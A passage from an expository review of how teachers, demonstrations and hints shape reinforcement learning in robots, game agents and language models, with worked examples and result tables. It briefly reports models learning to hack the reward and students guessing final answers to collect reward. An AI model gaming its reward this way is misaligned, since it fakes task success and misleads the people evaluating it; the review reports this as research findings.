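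*Policy shaping*, which Shane Griffith and colleagues proposed in 2013, leaves the reward alone and treats the teacher's labels as evidence about which action is right. The designer assumes that each label is correct with probability C. One form of the calculation judges each action separately. If an action has Δ more positive labels than negative ones, then

$$\Pr(a \text{ is right}) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

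The agent multiplies this by the probability that its own policy gives the action, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose C = 0.9 and the teacher has labelled the route "good" three times and the shortcut "bad" three times. The formula gives 0.9986 for the route and 0.0014 for the shortcut, or odds of 729 to 1. A robot with no preference of its own would take the shortcut once in 730 trips on average, and would have a 13% chance of trying it at least once in 100 trips.

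Trying the shortcut once might not be enough to make the robot switch to it. Under the softmax rule that Najar and Chetouani describe, an agent chooses each action with probability proportional to e raised to its Q-value. Once the robot knows both values, its own policy favours the shortcut by e⁴, or about 55 to 1. The labels favour the route by 729 to 1, so multiplying the two sets of odds leaves the route ahead by about 13 to 1. But a fixed set of labels can be outweighed, unlike the bonus. If the robot's own policy becomes more decisive as it gathers evidence, it will eventually switch to the shortcut.

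The figure of 729 is also too high a measure of what the teacher knows, because the formula treats the three labels on each action as independent. A teacher who has never tried the shortcut will make the same mistake three times. If the robot counted the repeated labels as one, the odds would be 9 to 1 and it would take the shortcut on one trip in ten. A teacher who is right 90% of the time overall can also be wrong mainly about unfamiliar options, where the robot has the most to discover.

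### What teachers leave out

Experiments with robots show that guidance narrows what an agent learns, but they don't always show that the agent is worse off for it. In *Social Learning Mechanisms for Robots*, Thomaz and Cakmak report a larger study with Leonardo, the robot that learned to open a toy box. The new boxes had a button, a slider and a switch, and could change colour, open and play a song. Nine people who knew how the box worked tried to teach the robot to turn the light blue, open the lid and play the song. The researchers compared these sessions with ones in which the robot explored alone.

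| Average per session | Alone | With a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Actions before reaching any of the three goals | 11.2 | 3.56 |
| Tasks learned in total | 10.4 | 7.55 |
| Tasks learned about opening the lid | 1.0 | 1.77 |
| Test positions, out of five, from which it could open the lid | 0.58 | 1.56 |

Breazeal and Thomaz (2008), in *Learning from human teachers with Socially Guided Exploration*, also report that guided robots learned a more focused and efficient set of tasks than robots on their own, which learned a broader set. In the single sessions that Thomaz and Breazeal had compared a year earlier, however, the robot created more tasks under guidance (six) than alone (four).

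The guided robots were better at what their teachers wanted. Thomaz and Cakmak suggest that the extra tasks a robot learns alone could be useful later, but they did not test this. None of the nine teachers focused on the song, the most complex effect.

A second robot, Junior, provides a clearer example of what teachers missed. Junior could poke or grasp five objects, and 14 people chose which object to put in front of it and where. Four of them never noticed that a poke could tip some of the objects over, so they gave Junior no examples of tipping. Most people also failed to notice that Junior could grasp objects placed very close to it. The researchers collected another set of examples in 756 trials, moving each object across the table a quarter of an inch at a time, and this set included such effects.

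People were still better than this exhaustive search at teaching rare effects they knew about. One box opened only in one orientation and a few positions. People often placed it that way and varied its position in small steps. Models trained on their examples were better at predicting rare effects, such as opening, than models trained on the exhaustive set, even on test cases from that set. Teachers directed the robot's practice towards the effects they knew, so it learned those effects better but did not learn others.

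### How much practice to give up

In *Informational Trade-offs of Learning from Expert Demonstration*, Gelpi, Tang and Cunningham (2022) varied how much of an agent's experience came from an expert. The agent lived on a 10-by-10 grid with two bushes it could eat from and, in some games, a wolf that hunted it. It trained for 200,000 games. The expert, an already trained program, played 0, 12.5, 25, 50 or 100% of them, depending on the condition, and the agent learned from the recordings.

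In 10,000 new games, agents trained on 25% expert games survived longest. They beat agents trained only on expert games by 1.08 standard deviations and agents trained on none by 1.40, both large differences. Every mixture did better than either extreme, and learning only from the expert was better than learning alone.

Agents trained only on expert games learned to avoid the wolf but did not reliably learn to eat, and their survival stopped improving at about 15 turns. They began each test game with 15 units of energy and used some with every action, so many of them probably starved. The expert knew how to eat, so the teacher was not hiding a better strategy from them. They more likely failed because they never saw what happened after their own mistakes. The experiment shows that agents benefit from some practice of their own, but it varied only the number of demonstrations, so it provides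 little evidence about how specific they should be.

Burn, Crabbe and Hwa (2021), in *Let's Do the Time Warp Again*, found a sign that advice that brings quick results can be worse in the long run. They asked 49 students to teach an agent to play Frogger, a video game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. Each student had ten minutes and could pause the game, rewind it and take over the controls. The agents then kept learning without help until they stopped improving. Their final average score was 40.96, compared with 26.38 for agents that never had a teacher.

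Burn and colleagues then divided the students into "good" and "bad" teachers, according to how well their agents played when the lessons ended. The agents of the "bad" teachers finished with the higher average, 42.22 against 39.27 (p = 0.006). The researchers suggest that these teachers had led their agents to explore more of the game, but they did not measure exploration. They repeated the training 30 times from each student's lesson, so the 1,470 final agents represent only 49 teachers. If the statistical test counted every agent separately, it overstated the evidence. Both groups finished far ahead of the agents without a teacher, so even the advice that seemed to limit later learning was much better than none.

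### Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning

When developers fine-tune a language model on a teacher's solutions, the model becomes less likely to solve problems in other ways. Suppose fine-tuning cuts a model's chance of taking a shortcut the teacher didn't use from 10% to 0.1%. In a GRPO group of eight attempts, the chance that at least one takes the shortcut falls from 57% to 0.8%. If all eight attempts follow the teacher's route, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. DeepSeek's researchers skipped fine-tuning for R1-Zero because of a similar worry.

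Researchers use two measures of how far fine-tuning has narrowed a model. *Entropy* measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It is 0 when the model is certain of one token and 0.69 when it splits its probability evenly between two. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Pass@1 measures how reliably the model solves problems, and pass@k for large k measures how many it can solve at all.

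Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, fine-tuned a small programming model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, on solutions to 5,000 problems. They stopped at five points between 1.0 and 5.8 epochs (passes through the data) and trained each resulting version for 400 steps with GRPO. The scores below are averages over three runs. The last column comes from a test with 128 attempts per problem, and the column before it comes from checks during training with 20 attempts per problem.

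| Epochs of fine-tuning | Entropy | Pass@1 before RL | Highest pass@10 during RL | Pass@10 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 0.151 | 0.806 | 0.597 |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.750 | 0.643 |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.671 | 0.594 |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 0.173 | 0.608 | 0.566 |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 0.187 | 0.481 | 0.553 |

The version that looked best before reinforcement learning ended up worst on both measures. It is unclear how much worse, because the gap between the shortest and longest fine-tuning is 0.325 in the checks during training but 0.044 in the larger test. The two columns are not on the same scale, since the version with 5.8 epochs scored higher in the larger test than at its peak in the training checks. In the larger test, every version had a lower pass@10 after reinforcement learning than before it.

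Aphale and Liu explain the result by the lack of variety within a group. If a model solves a problem with probability p, all eight attempts fail with probability (1 − p)⁸, which exceeds one half when p drops below 8.3%. In one run, the version with 5.8 epochs succeeded 8.5% of the time after 50 steps and 2% after 200, when about 85% of groups would contain no success. Such groups give the model no signal to learn from, which explains why it stops improving but not why it gets worse. Aphale and Liu attribute the decline to side effects of the optimiser, such as leftover momentum.

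They repeated the experiment with a larger model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, which solved 35 to 41% of problems before reinforcement learning. The extra fine-tuning did not hurt this model's results. All four versions finished with a pass@10 between 0.84 and 0.89, and the version with the least fine-tuning scored lowest.

In Aphale and Liu's small model, fine-tuning hardly changed the chance of solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts, so correct answers had not disappeared. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, did find such a loss when they fine-tuned a model on mathematics for 32 epochs instead of 2. The longer training cut entropy from 0.184 to 0.024 and raised pass@1 slightly, from 15.2% to 15.8%, but lowered the share of problems the model could solve in several attempts from 30.5% to 27.0%. The 32-epoch model then gained less from reinforcement learning. A model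 trained for less than two epochs solved only 23.4% in several attempts.

In the largest study, *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters and tested them on seven sets of mathematics problems. Models that scored higher after fine-tuning usually also scored higher after reinforcement learning. In one set of experiments with Llama 3, however, the score after fine-tuning explained only 43% of the variation in the final score. A Mistral model's score after fine-tuning kept rising for four epochs, but its score after reinforcement learning stopped rising after two epochs of fine-tuning. More epochs of fine-tuning made a Qwen3 model score much higher before reinforcement learning but lowered its final score.

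Even a little fine-tuning seems to hurt some models. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reports that after reinforcement learning, models first fine-tuned for 10 steps on a general set of examples performed about as well as the untouched base model, while those fine-tuned for more than 20 steps performed clearly worse. Twenty steps covered only 2.5% of the examples. The researchers ran reinforcement learning for at most 100 iterations, so the fine-tuned models might have caught up later.

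Other models could hardly learn without fine-tuning. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025), the base model followed the task so poorly that almost all its attempts scored low and training collapsed. Models that started reinforcement learning with little or no fine-tuning also learned to hack the reward. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) compared versions fine-tuned for 1,000 to 4,000 steps. Performance after reinforcement learning rose sharply at about 2,000 steps of fine-tuning, and further fine-tuning did not make the models harder to train.

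Fine-tuning can even help a model explore. *Towards Revealing the Effectiveness of Small-Scale Fine-tuning in R1-style Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that fine-tuning quickly changes how a model begins its answers, while reinforcement learning does so slowly. Making the model's choices more random did not have the same benefit.

According to the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), fine-tuning is essential when a model lacks knowledge of the task or rarely produces a good attempt. This explains why some models need examples first, but it does not predict which models too many examples will harm. They harmed Aphale and Liu's weaker model but not their stronger one. The Qwen3 model in Kang and colleagues' study also performed worse, even though it could already learn well without the examples.

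Three comparisons suggest that narrowing causes some of the harm, regardless of the amount of training. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned models on equal numbers of examples. Models that saw only the shortest solutions improved fastest at first, but after reinforcement learning they often performed worse than models that had seen solutions of varied length. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) tested a method that keeps entropy higher. Its model improved more slowly at the start of reinforcement learning than a normally fine-tuned one, then overtook it. In *PriFT* (2026), a method called DFT produced a stronger model than standard fine-tuning did, but that model gained less from reinforcement learning, especially on pass@16.

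All these studies compare scores. None identifies a specific better solution that the examples had made unlikely, which would be the equivalent of the shortcut.

### Precise and broad advice to people

People explore less after specific teaching too. In *The double-edged sword of pedagogy*, Elizabeth Bonawitz and colleagues (2011) gave preschool children a toy with several hidden functions. Some children watched an adult who seemed to know the toy deliberately demonstrate one function, while others watched an adult seem to discover it by accident. Those who saw the deliberate demonstration played with the toy for less time and found fewer of its other functions. Children explored more if someone interrupted the demonstration. A child can reasonably assume that a teacher who had time to finish would have shown anything else worth knowing. The teacher in the route example gives the same false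 impression by never mentioning the shortcut.

Blaettchen and Sinchaisri, in *Precise or Broad?*, varied how specific advice was while keeping its timing and frequency the same. Participants drove a simulated electric car and decided where and how much to charge it. Precise advice gave an exact action, such as "Exit at this stop and charge 60%". Broad advice gave a rule, such as charging enough for this segment and the next. A computer derived both from the same optimal plan.

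In the first experiment, with 90 people, precise advice worked much better while it lasted. In the harder traffic condition, participants achieved 95% of the possible improvement with precise advice and 65% with broad advice. People with broad advice varied their charging more. After the advice stopped, they did slightly better than the precise-advice group on a longer map, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

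The second experiment, with 400 people, gave clearer results. Among participants who had received no explanations, those given broad advice later scored 0.87 on a moderately changed map, and those given precise advice scored 0.72. On a very different map, both groups scored 0.86. Broad advice therefore seems to help people adapt to some changes but not others. The experiments show that precise advice reduced exploration, but because the advice was optimal, they could not show that it kept people from finding a better strategy.

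### When advice is overspecific

Specific advice is overspecific only when it rules out a better option or makes that option very improbable. An exact instruction to follow the best route does the robot no harm as long as the task stays the same. If a better road opens later, the same instruction becomes overspecific, even though the teacher was right at the time.

For advice to block exploration, the agent must also have been able to find the better option without it. Toro Icarte and colleagues tested their agents on ten random maps, each with four rooms full of holes and nails. Without advice, the agent never reached the last door in 50,000 steps. Advice that rules out an excellent path through the fourth room does not hurt this agent, because it would never have got there, but the same advice could hold back an agent that trains a hundred times longer.

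If the agent could find the better option, the harm depends on how long the advice lasts and how much weight it has. A temporary bias does little damage if the agent is still exploring when the bias ends. A permanent reward bonus does lasting damage once its total exceeds the difference between the two options, which is 4 in the route example. Repeated labels do damage for as long as they outweigh what the agent has learned on its own.

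Experiments on artificial agents rarely separate the specificity of advice from its amount, so it is less clear which matters more. Gelpi and colleagues varied only the number of demonstrations. Extra epochs of fine-tuning add training, but they also make the model reproduce each example more exactly.

A calculation shows why the two need to be separated. In the ten-step task with four actions at each step, if a better path differs from the teacher's at a single step, a teacher who dictates the action at five random steps rules it out half the time. Another teacher comments on all ten steps but allows two actions at each, the known action and one picked at random from the other three. This teacher rules out the better path two thirds of the time. Both teachers supply ten bits of information, but the less specific comments do more harm here because there are twice as many of them.

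An experiment could independently vary how many steps the advice covers and how many options it leaves open at each step. The task would have a better strategy that the teacher does not know. Researchers would train every agent for the same time and incorporate the advice in the same way. A group without advice would show whether agents can find the better strategy at all. The researchers would record whether each agent ever tries that strategy and whether it still uses it after the advice ends, because never finding the strategy is a different problem from trying it and returning to the advised one.

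Researchers could fine-tune copies of one language model on equal numbers of solutions of similar length and difficulty, for the same number of epochs. Some copies would see only one method and others would see several, but none would see the best method. The researchers would then give every copy the same reinforcement learning, and repeat the experiment with more epochs of fine-tuning. If specificity is the main problem, copies that saw several methods should find the best method more often than copies that saw one, at every number of epochs. If the amount of fine-tuning is the main problem, both groups should find the best method less often as the epochs increase, with little difference between them.

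## How a learner can surpass its teacher

The delivery robot in the previous section could do better than its teacher's advice if the advice faded while the robot was still exploring and the reward still favoured the shortcut. Most methods that try to use a teacher to speed up early learning without limiting the agent's final performance rely on the same combination. The teacher influences what the agent tries, and a reward independent of the teacher's opinion determines what the agent learns to repeat.

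Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023), in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, point out that a reward function normally both defines which behaviour is best and guides the agent towards it. They argue that a person can help guide the agent while the reward function still defines which behaviour is best.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Feedback-based Exploration*, Scholten, Wout and colleagues (2019) trained an agent on a simulated moon landing, with a program as its teacher. The program could fly the spacecraft but not land it, and its only feedback was whether to push a control up or down. The agent also received the task's own reward, which included 100 points for coming to rest, and it learned to land.

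The agent could surpass its teacher because it could choose its own action over the corrected one. One network learned to predict the corrected action in each state. The agent compared the estimated value of that action with the value of its own choice and took the better one, so corrections mattered most early on. An agent that learned from corrections alone, with no reward, failed when more than 10% of the corrections were wrong, while the agent that learned from both corrections and reward was hardly affected.

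This approach fails when the only reward is the teacher's approval. Suppose the delivery robot's teacher scores each trip and distrusts the shortcut, so the known route gets a 6 and the shortcut a 4. A robot that tries every route and learns perfectly will still settle on the known one. If the teacher scored the arrival time instead, the robot would choose the shortcut. Both scores come from a person, but only the second measures a result, which is the distinction Silver and Sutton draw with their cake example.

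### From demonstrations to breadcrumbs

Researchers worked out several versions of this idea between 2018 and 2023. In *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (DQfD, 2018), Hester and colleagues kept human demonstrations in the agent's memory permanently. The agent first trains on the demonstrations, then acts for itself and learns from a mixture of the teacher's experience and its own. Ordinary Q-learning updates apply to both. The demonstrations get an additional penalty:

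$$\max_{a}\big[\,Q(s,a) + \ell(a_E,a)\,\big] - Q(s,a_E)$$

Here a_E is the teacher's action, and ℓ is 0 for that action and a fixed margin for every other action. The penalty is zero only when the estimated value of the teacher's action is higher than that of every other action by at least the margin.

DQfD played 42 Atari games and beat its best human demonstration in 14 of them. A strong agent without demonstrations needed 83 million steps on average to catch up with DQfD. But the penalty applies whether or not the teacher was right. If the robot has correctly measured the teacher's route at 6 and the shortcut at 10, the penalty still raises its estimate for the route and lowers its estimate for the shortcut, while the Q-learning updates push both back.

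Nair and colleagues removed this conflict in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2018) with a rule known as the Q-filter. The agent imitates a demonstrated action a_i only where it estimates that action to be better than its own:

$$\sum_i \mathbf{1}\big[\,Q(s_i,a_i) > Q(s_i,\pi(s_i))\,\big]\;\lVert \pi(s_i) - a_i \rVert^2$$

Once the robot chooses the shortcut and values it at 10, the condition in the bracket is false and the robot stops imitating at that junction. In simulated block-stacking tasks, agents trained this way often outperformed their demonstrator. But the filter depends on accurate value estimates. A robot that has never tried the shortcut may value it at zero, in which case it keeps imitating. The filter therefore corrects a bad example only after the agent has found something better.

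In Jump-Start RL (Uchendu et al., 2023), the teacher is a guide policy that plays the first part of each attempt, and the learner plays the rest. When the learner does well enough, it takes over a little earlier in later attempts.

In the ten-step task with four actions per step, if the guide plays the first nine steps correctly, the learner has to find only the last action, which takes four attempts on average. The learner then takes over from step nine. It already knows step ten, so it again needs about four attempts. Handing over all ten steps this way takes about 40 attempts, compared with more than a million for random search. By the end the guide plays no part, so the learner can leave the guide's route. But it has practised only from places the guide visited, and it still has to explore to find a better path elsewhere.

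Torne and colleagues went further and kept human judgement out of the policy's training almost entirely. Their method, Human Guided Exploration (HuGE), works in a loop:

1. People see two situations the robot has reached and say which is closer to the goal.
2. A model learns from these comparisons to estimate the distance to the goal.
3. The robot returns to a situation that the model rates as promising, which the researchers call a breadcrumb, and acts at random from there.
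4. The policy trains on the recordings, treating each situation the robot actually reached as if it had been the goal all along.

Step 4 does not use the human answers. If the robot was trying to put a cup on a shelf but put it on the table, the recording is still a correct example of how to put a cup on a table. A wrong comparison makes the robot explore in an unhelpful place, but it does not train the policy to treat a failure as a success.

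In simulation, the robot learned more slowly from noisy comparisons but still found a solution. The researchers collected 2,678 comparisons for a simulated kitchen task from 109 people in 13 countries, most of whom took less than two minutes to give about 30 answers. The robot learned faster from these than from comparisons generated by a simple formula. A real robot that had first imitated five demonstrations learned a pick-and-place task from about 130 comparisons over 20 hours.

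Torne and colleagues argue that bad feedback only delays the policy's convergence to the best solution. That delay is acceptable in a maze with four rooms, but in a task as large as the ten-step search, the policy could in practice never converge, because a robot that people consistently send the wrong way is little better off than one that explores alone.

The simplest head start is still to imitate a teacher and then switch to reinforcement learning. In *The Blindfolded Controller*, Khan, Dixit and colleagues (2026) tested this approach with a teacher that needs no training on the task. The teacher is a decision model, which takes a description of the situation and outputs a probability for each listed action, without access to the reward. They trained a small network to copy the teacher's choices, then trained it further with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

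In the Mountain Car task, a car with a weak engine has to rock its way up a hill, and the reward penalises effort. PPO alone learned to stand still and scored 0. The teacher scored 88.0, and the agent that started from the teacher's behaviour reached 93.3. In Lunar Lander, the teacher landed in 18 of 20 test episodes and the trained agent landed in all 20.

Across seven tasks, the better of two versions of the method beat PPO alone every time and the teacher five times. Choosing the better version afterwards makes the method look slightly better than it is. In a parking task, for example, one version scored −15.6 and the other −26.2, while PPO alone scored −16.9. Both versions scored below their teacher in the remaining two tasks, which involve finding a way through a series of rooms. The agents had a reward that the teacher lacked, so an independent reward makes it possible to surpass a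 teacher but does not guarantee it.

### When to spend a limited amount of advice

A human teacher cannot comment on every step. In *Teaching on a Budget* (2013), Torrey and Taylor gave a teacher program a fixed number of pieces of advice and compared ways of spending them. The obvious way is to use them all at the start. Another is to save them for states where the choice matters, which the teacher measures with its own Q-values:

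$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

When Leonardo's toy box is red, the best action is worth 0.9 and the others 0.81, so this formula gives an importance of 0.09. When the box is green, sliding right is worth 1, while pressing turns the box red again and is worth only 0.81, so the importance is 0.19. A teacher with one hint left should therefore save it for the green box.

Torrey and Taylor found that the effect of a fixed amount of advice depended on when the student received it. In the game Pac-Man, advice on important states helped more than advice given early. Waiting until the student was about to make a mistake in an important state also helped, because the teacher then used no advice on choices the student would have got right. Suay did something similar with the sorting robot after its first 20 actions.

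But the formula inherits the teacher's errors. A teacher that wrongly believes the shortcut leads nowhere would value it at 0 and the known route at 6. The junction would then seem to be the most important place on the map, so the teacher would give its advice where it does the most harm.

Later methods let the student ask for advice. *Agent-Aware Training for Agent-Agnostic Action Advising in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Wei, Liu and colleagues, describes a weakness in each of the two usual ways of deciding when to ask. A student that asks when it is uncertain judges this poorly early in training, when its estimates are bad. A system that asks whenever a state is new, by a measure that ignores what the student has learned, wastes advice on things the student has already mastered. The proposed method trains a separate network on the student's past experience, uses it to detect states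 that are unusual compared with that experience, and asks for advice in those states. The paper reports faster learning than earlier methods in a grid world, Lunar Lander and six Atari games.

Their student also trains a model of the teacher's answers. It uses this model when the predictions are fairly certain, since certainty suggests that the state resembles ones where the teacher gave advice. The student earns a bonus on steps where it receives advice from either source, but the bonus for reused advice shrinks over time. This limits the risk of reusing advice, which can repeat a few mistaken answers over many more steps than the teacher's advice budget would allow.

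### Guiding language models through problems they cannot solve

A language model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail, and fine-tuning it beforehand may narrow what it tries. Since 2025, researchers have therefore tried to help it during reinforcement learning, usually with a stronger model.

LUFFY, which Yan and colleagues presented in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (2025), adds a stronger model's complete solution to the group of the student's own attempts. Suppose a group has seven attempts by the student and one correct solution by the teacher. If all seven attempts fail, the average reward is 0.125, and the teacher's solution scores 0.875 above it. If four succeed, the difference is 0.375, and if all seven succeed, it is zero. The teacher's influence therefore fades automatically as the student masters a problem.

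The student would tend to learn mostly the parts of the solution it already found likely. LUFFY therefore changes the weights. Without the change, a token's weight equals its probability p under the student, so a token at 90% counts 90 times as much as one at 1%. With the change, the weight is

$$\frac{\gamma\,p}{(p+\gamma)^2}$$

where γ = 0.1 is a constant unrelated to the discount factor. The two tokens then have weights of 0.09 and 0.083. The surprising steps, which are the ones worth learning from a teacher, count nearly as much as the familiar ones. Yan and colleagues report an average gain of more than six points over earlier reinforcement learning methods on six mathematics tests.

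Jiang, Han and colleagues (2025) object in *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that whole solutions still tie the student to one path. A policy that always succeeds and spreads its probability over K different solutions can have entropy of at most log K, which is 0 for one solution and 4.6 for a hundred. A student that knows only the teacher's solution must therefore lose all its variety to become reliable.

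Their method, MENTOR, brings in the teacher only where the student hesitates. Each token comes from a mixture of the two models:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}} = (1-w)\,\pi_{\text{student}} + w\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}, \qquad w = \min\left(1, \frac{H}{H_0}\right)$$

H is the student's entropy at that token, and H₀ is a threshold set from the most uncertain tokens in the batch. If H₀ is 0.69 and the student gives two tokens equal probability, the next token comes entirely from the teacher. If the student instead gives one token 99% and the other 1%, its entropy is 0.056 and the teacher's share is 8%.

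The student also writes attempts without help. A guided attempt earns credit only for how much it beats the unguided average, and guided failures carry no penalty. The weight on this credit shrinks during training, so the student ends up practising mostly alone.

The comparison covered three models and nine tests, six of them in mathematics. QuestA, another method in the table, gives the student the first half of a solution as a hint.

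| Average score (%) | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.1 | 17.1 | 29.7 |
| Reinforcement learning without a teacher | 20.6 | 31.0 | 42.8 |
| LUFFY (whole solutions) | 21.5 | 31.1 | 42.8 |
| QuestA (half solutions) | 19.0 | 31.8 | 44.1 |
| MENTOR (uncertain tokens only) | 23.8 | 35.3 | 46.7 |

LUFFY's advantage almost disappears here, which shows that a gain in one paper is weak evidence of a gain in another setting. The original result may still hold, since the training problems and models differ, and researchers rarely tune a rival method as carefully as their own.

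Jiang and colleagues also measured variety and found that entropy fell more slowly with MENTOR than without a teacher and settled slightly higher. On Qwen2.5 7B, training without a teacher left pass@32 at or below the untrained model's level, while all three guided methods raised it, MENTOR the most. MENTOR's student was also more selective than LUFFY's in what it copied from the teacher. LUFFY's student copied filler such as "okay" and "wait", while MENTOR's used "verify" and "check" more often and kept less of the filler. Counting words is a crude way to identify strategies, so the pass@32 result is stronger evidence.

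POPE (Privileged On-Policy Exploration) targets problems the student almost never solves. The prompt includes the opening of a reference solution and an instruction to continue without repeating it, which is like revealing the first five steps of the ten-step task. The reward depends on the student's own continuation. Training also includes the same problems without the opening, in the hope that a student that can finish from halfway will learn to reach the halfway point on its own. Unlike LUFFY, POPE never trains the student to reproduce the teacher's words.

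Giving the learner a fixed share of the solution can backfire, as QuestA's result with Llama shows. *Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for the smallest hint that works. Its agents answer questions by searching the web, and the hints are lists of actions from someone who completed the task, without the reasoning behind them.

The agent first tries each task several times alone. It receives the opening actions of the list only if every attempt fails. These appear in its prompt as a plan that it may depart from. A binary search finds the shortest opening that produces a success. Training then adjusts how the agent behaves without the plan, and each token's weight starts as its probability without the plan divided by its probability with it. A token with a probability of 5% without the plan and 50% with it therefore starts with a weight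 of 0.1. These weights become less stable the more the plan changes the agent's behaviour, which is why the plan should be short.

| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, accuracy (%) | GAIA | WebWalkerQA | XBench | BrowseComp-ZH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 25.2 | 12.1 | 18.0 | 15.3 |
| With action guidance | 35.9 | 39.9 | 37.0 | 20.4 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 36.9 | 32.2 | 17.0 | 26.3 |
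| Fine-tuning, then action guidance | 40.8 | 37.1 | 25.0 | 28.0 |

Guidance performed about as well as the usual combination of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, without the side effect of a lower score on GPQA, a science test unrelated to web search. The guided agent scored 36.9% on it, and the fine-tuned ones scored about 30%.

The timing of the hints mattered a great deal. When the researchers gave guidance without waiting for the agent to fail, the GAIA score fell to 24.3%, just below reinforcement learning alone. But these tests are small. The GAIA percentages are consistent with a set of 103 questions, which would make the main gain 11 questions. Adding 10% irrelevant actions to the hints appeared to improve the score by four questions, which suggests that chance can produce differences of that size. Ji and colleagues also found that more groups of attempts contained both successes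 and failures. This gave the agent more to learn from, but it is only weak evidence of how varied its solutions were.

A teacher's solution can also serve as a series of checkpoints. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) extracts intermediate results from a reference solution, such as a lemma in a proof. The student works alone and earns a point for each of these results it reaches, whatever reasoning it uses.

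In the previous section, bonuses for intermediate steps made the delivery robot prefer the known route to the better shortcut. Progressive point matching avoids this by counting reaching the goal as reaching every checkpoint. If the known route has five checkpoints including the destination, a robot that arrives by the shortcut earns all five points. Fu and colleagues prove that this keeps the best policies the same as under a reward for the final answer alone, provided that some policy reaches the goal practically every time.

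Without that condition, the reward can still mislead the robot. Suppose its known route reliably reaches the fourth checkpoint but never the destination, while a risky shortcut reaches the destination half the time and earns no points when it fails. The known route earns 4 points and the shortcut averages 2.5, so the reward favors the known route even though only the shortcut ever completes a delivery.

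The gain should grow with the length of the task. If a problem has n parts and the student solves each with probability p, the signal-to-noise ratio of a final-answer reward shrinks in proportion to p^(n/2). With p = 0.5, adding ten parts divides the ratio by 32. On synthetic arithmetic problems of the shortest length, reinforcement learning with a final-answer reward solved 68% and the new method solved 65%. At twice that length they solved 8% and 42%, respectively, and at three times the length 9% and 19%.

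Results on real mathematics were less clear. On the 2025 AIME, the method scored 53.5% on a single attempt, below GRPO's 56.0%, but its pass@8 was higher, at 74.8% compared with 72.7%. On another contest, HMMT, it was ahead of GRPO on both measures. On problems that the untrained model had failed in all 16 attempts, it did better than POPE, the best of the other methods.

In the same experiment, the reference solutions were useful as checkpoints but worked poorly as examples to imitate. A student fine-tuned on them had the highest pass@8 of all on the training problems, 60.9%, but its pass@8 on AIME fell from 74.0% before training to 24.6%.

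Fu and colleagues use another language model to judge which checkpoints a student has reached, so the reward still depends partly on that model's opinion. Their students did better after training with a limit of 4,000 tokens than with 8,000. Students sometimes finished by guessing under the longer limit, but under the shorter one they couldn't reach a final answer, so they had no reason to guess.

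### What carries over to human teachers

Most of these teachers are models, but a person could provide the worked solutions that LUFFY, POPE and progressive point matching need. Ji and colleagues chose action records partly because people constantly produce them by using computers. MENTOR needs the teacher's probability for every possible next token, in the student's own vocabulary. No person can supply that, although a person could still mark the points in a solution where the student should reconsider.

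People also write solutions in their own style and leave out steps that seem obvious to them. A method that copies every word would teach the learner those habits, while one that checks intermediate results would ignore most of them. This is a reason to expect checkpoints to transfer better to human teachers, but these experiments did not test that.

The language-model studies mainly compare students with models trained in other ways, not with their teachers. They show that students can perform better when they have help during training. The clearest cases of students surpassing their teachers come from games and control tasks, such as the 14 Atari games and the spacecraft landing task.

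### Human corrections in robot learning

Robots provide a more direct test, because the teacher is a person and the comparison with imitation is easy to make. In HIL-SERL (Luo et al., 2024), a person watches a real robot practise and takes over the controls when it is about to fail. The robot learns from these interventions, some initial demonstrations and its own attempts. Its reward comes from a classifier that detects from camera images whether the task is complete.

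Robots learned tasks that included inserting computer components and assembling furniture, and reached success rates at or near 100% after one to two and a half hours of training. On average, they succeeded twice as often as robots trained by imitation and worked 1.8 times as fast.

The robot's speed clearly improves on the teacher's way of doing the task, and it follows from the discount factor. Suppose γ is 0.97. A reward of 1 is worth 0.22 at the start if it comes after 50 steps, and 0.43 if it comes after 28. Reinforcement learning therefore favours the quicker movement, while imitation reproduces the person's pace, including the hesitations. People still define success by labelling images for the classifier, but they judge the finished result, not how the robot moved.

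In 2025, the company Physical Intelligence applied a similar combination to a large general-purpose robot model, π*0.6. The robot learns from demonstrations, corrections and its own practice. A separate network estimates how much each action improved the chance of finishing, and the policy learns which actions helped. On some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso and folding laundry, this training more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

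The system treats every human correction as a good action, regardless of the network's estimate. This is sensible when the person stops the robot from making an obvious mistake. But if the person interrupts an unfamiliar movement that would have worked, the robot learns the wrong lesson, and there is no Q-filter to protect against this.

The reward may be wrong as well. *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) combined a rough reward with occasional corrections in Atari games and simulated motorway driving. A person watched a short recording and could replace one action with a better one. Training alternated between learning from the reward and fitting these corrections with the same margin penalty as DQfD.

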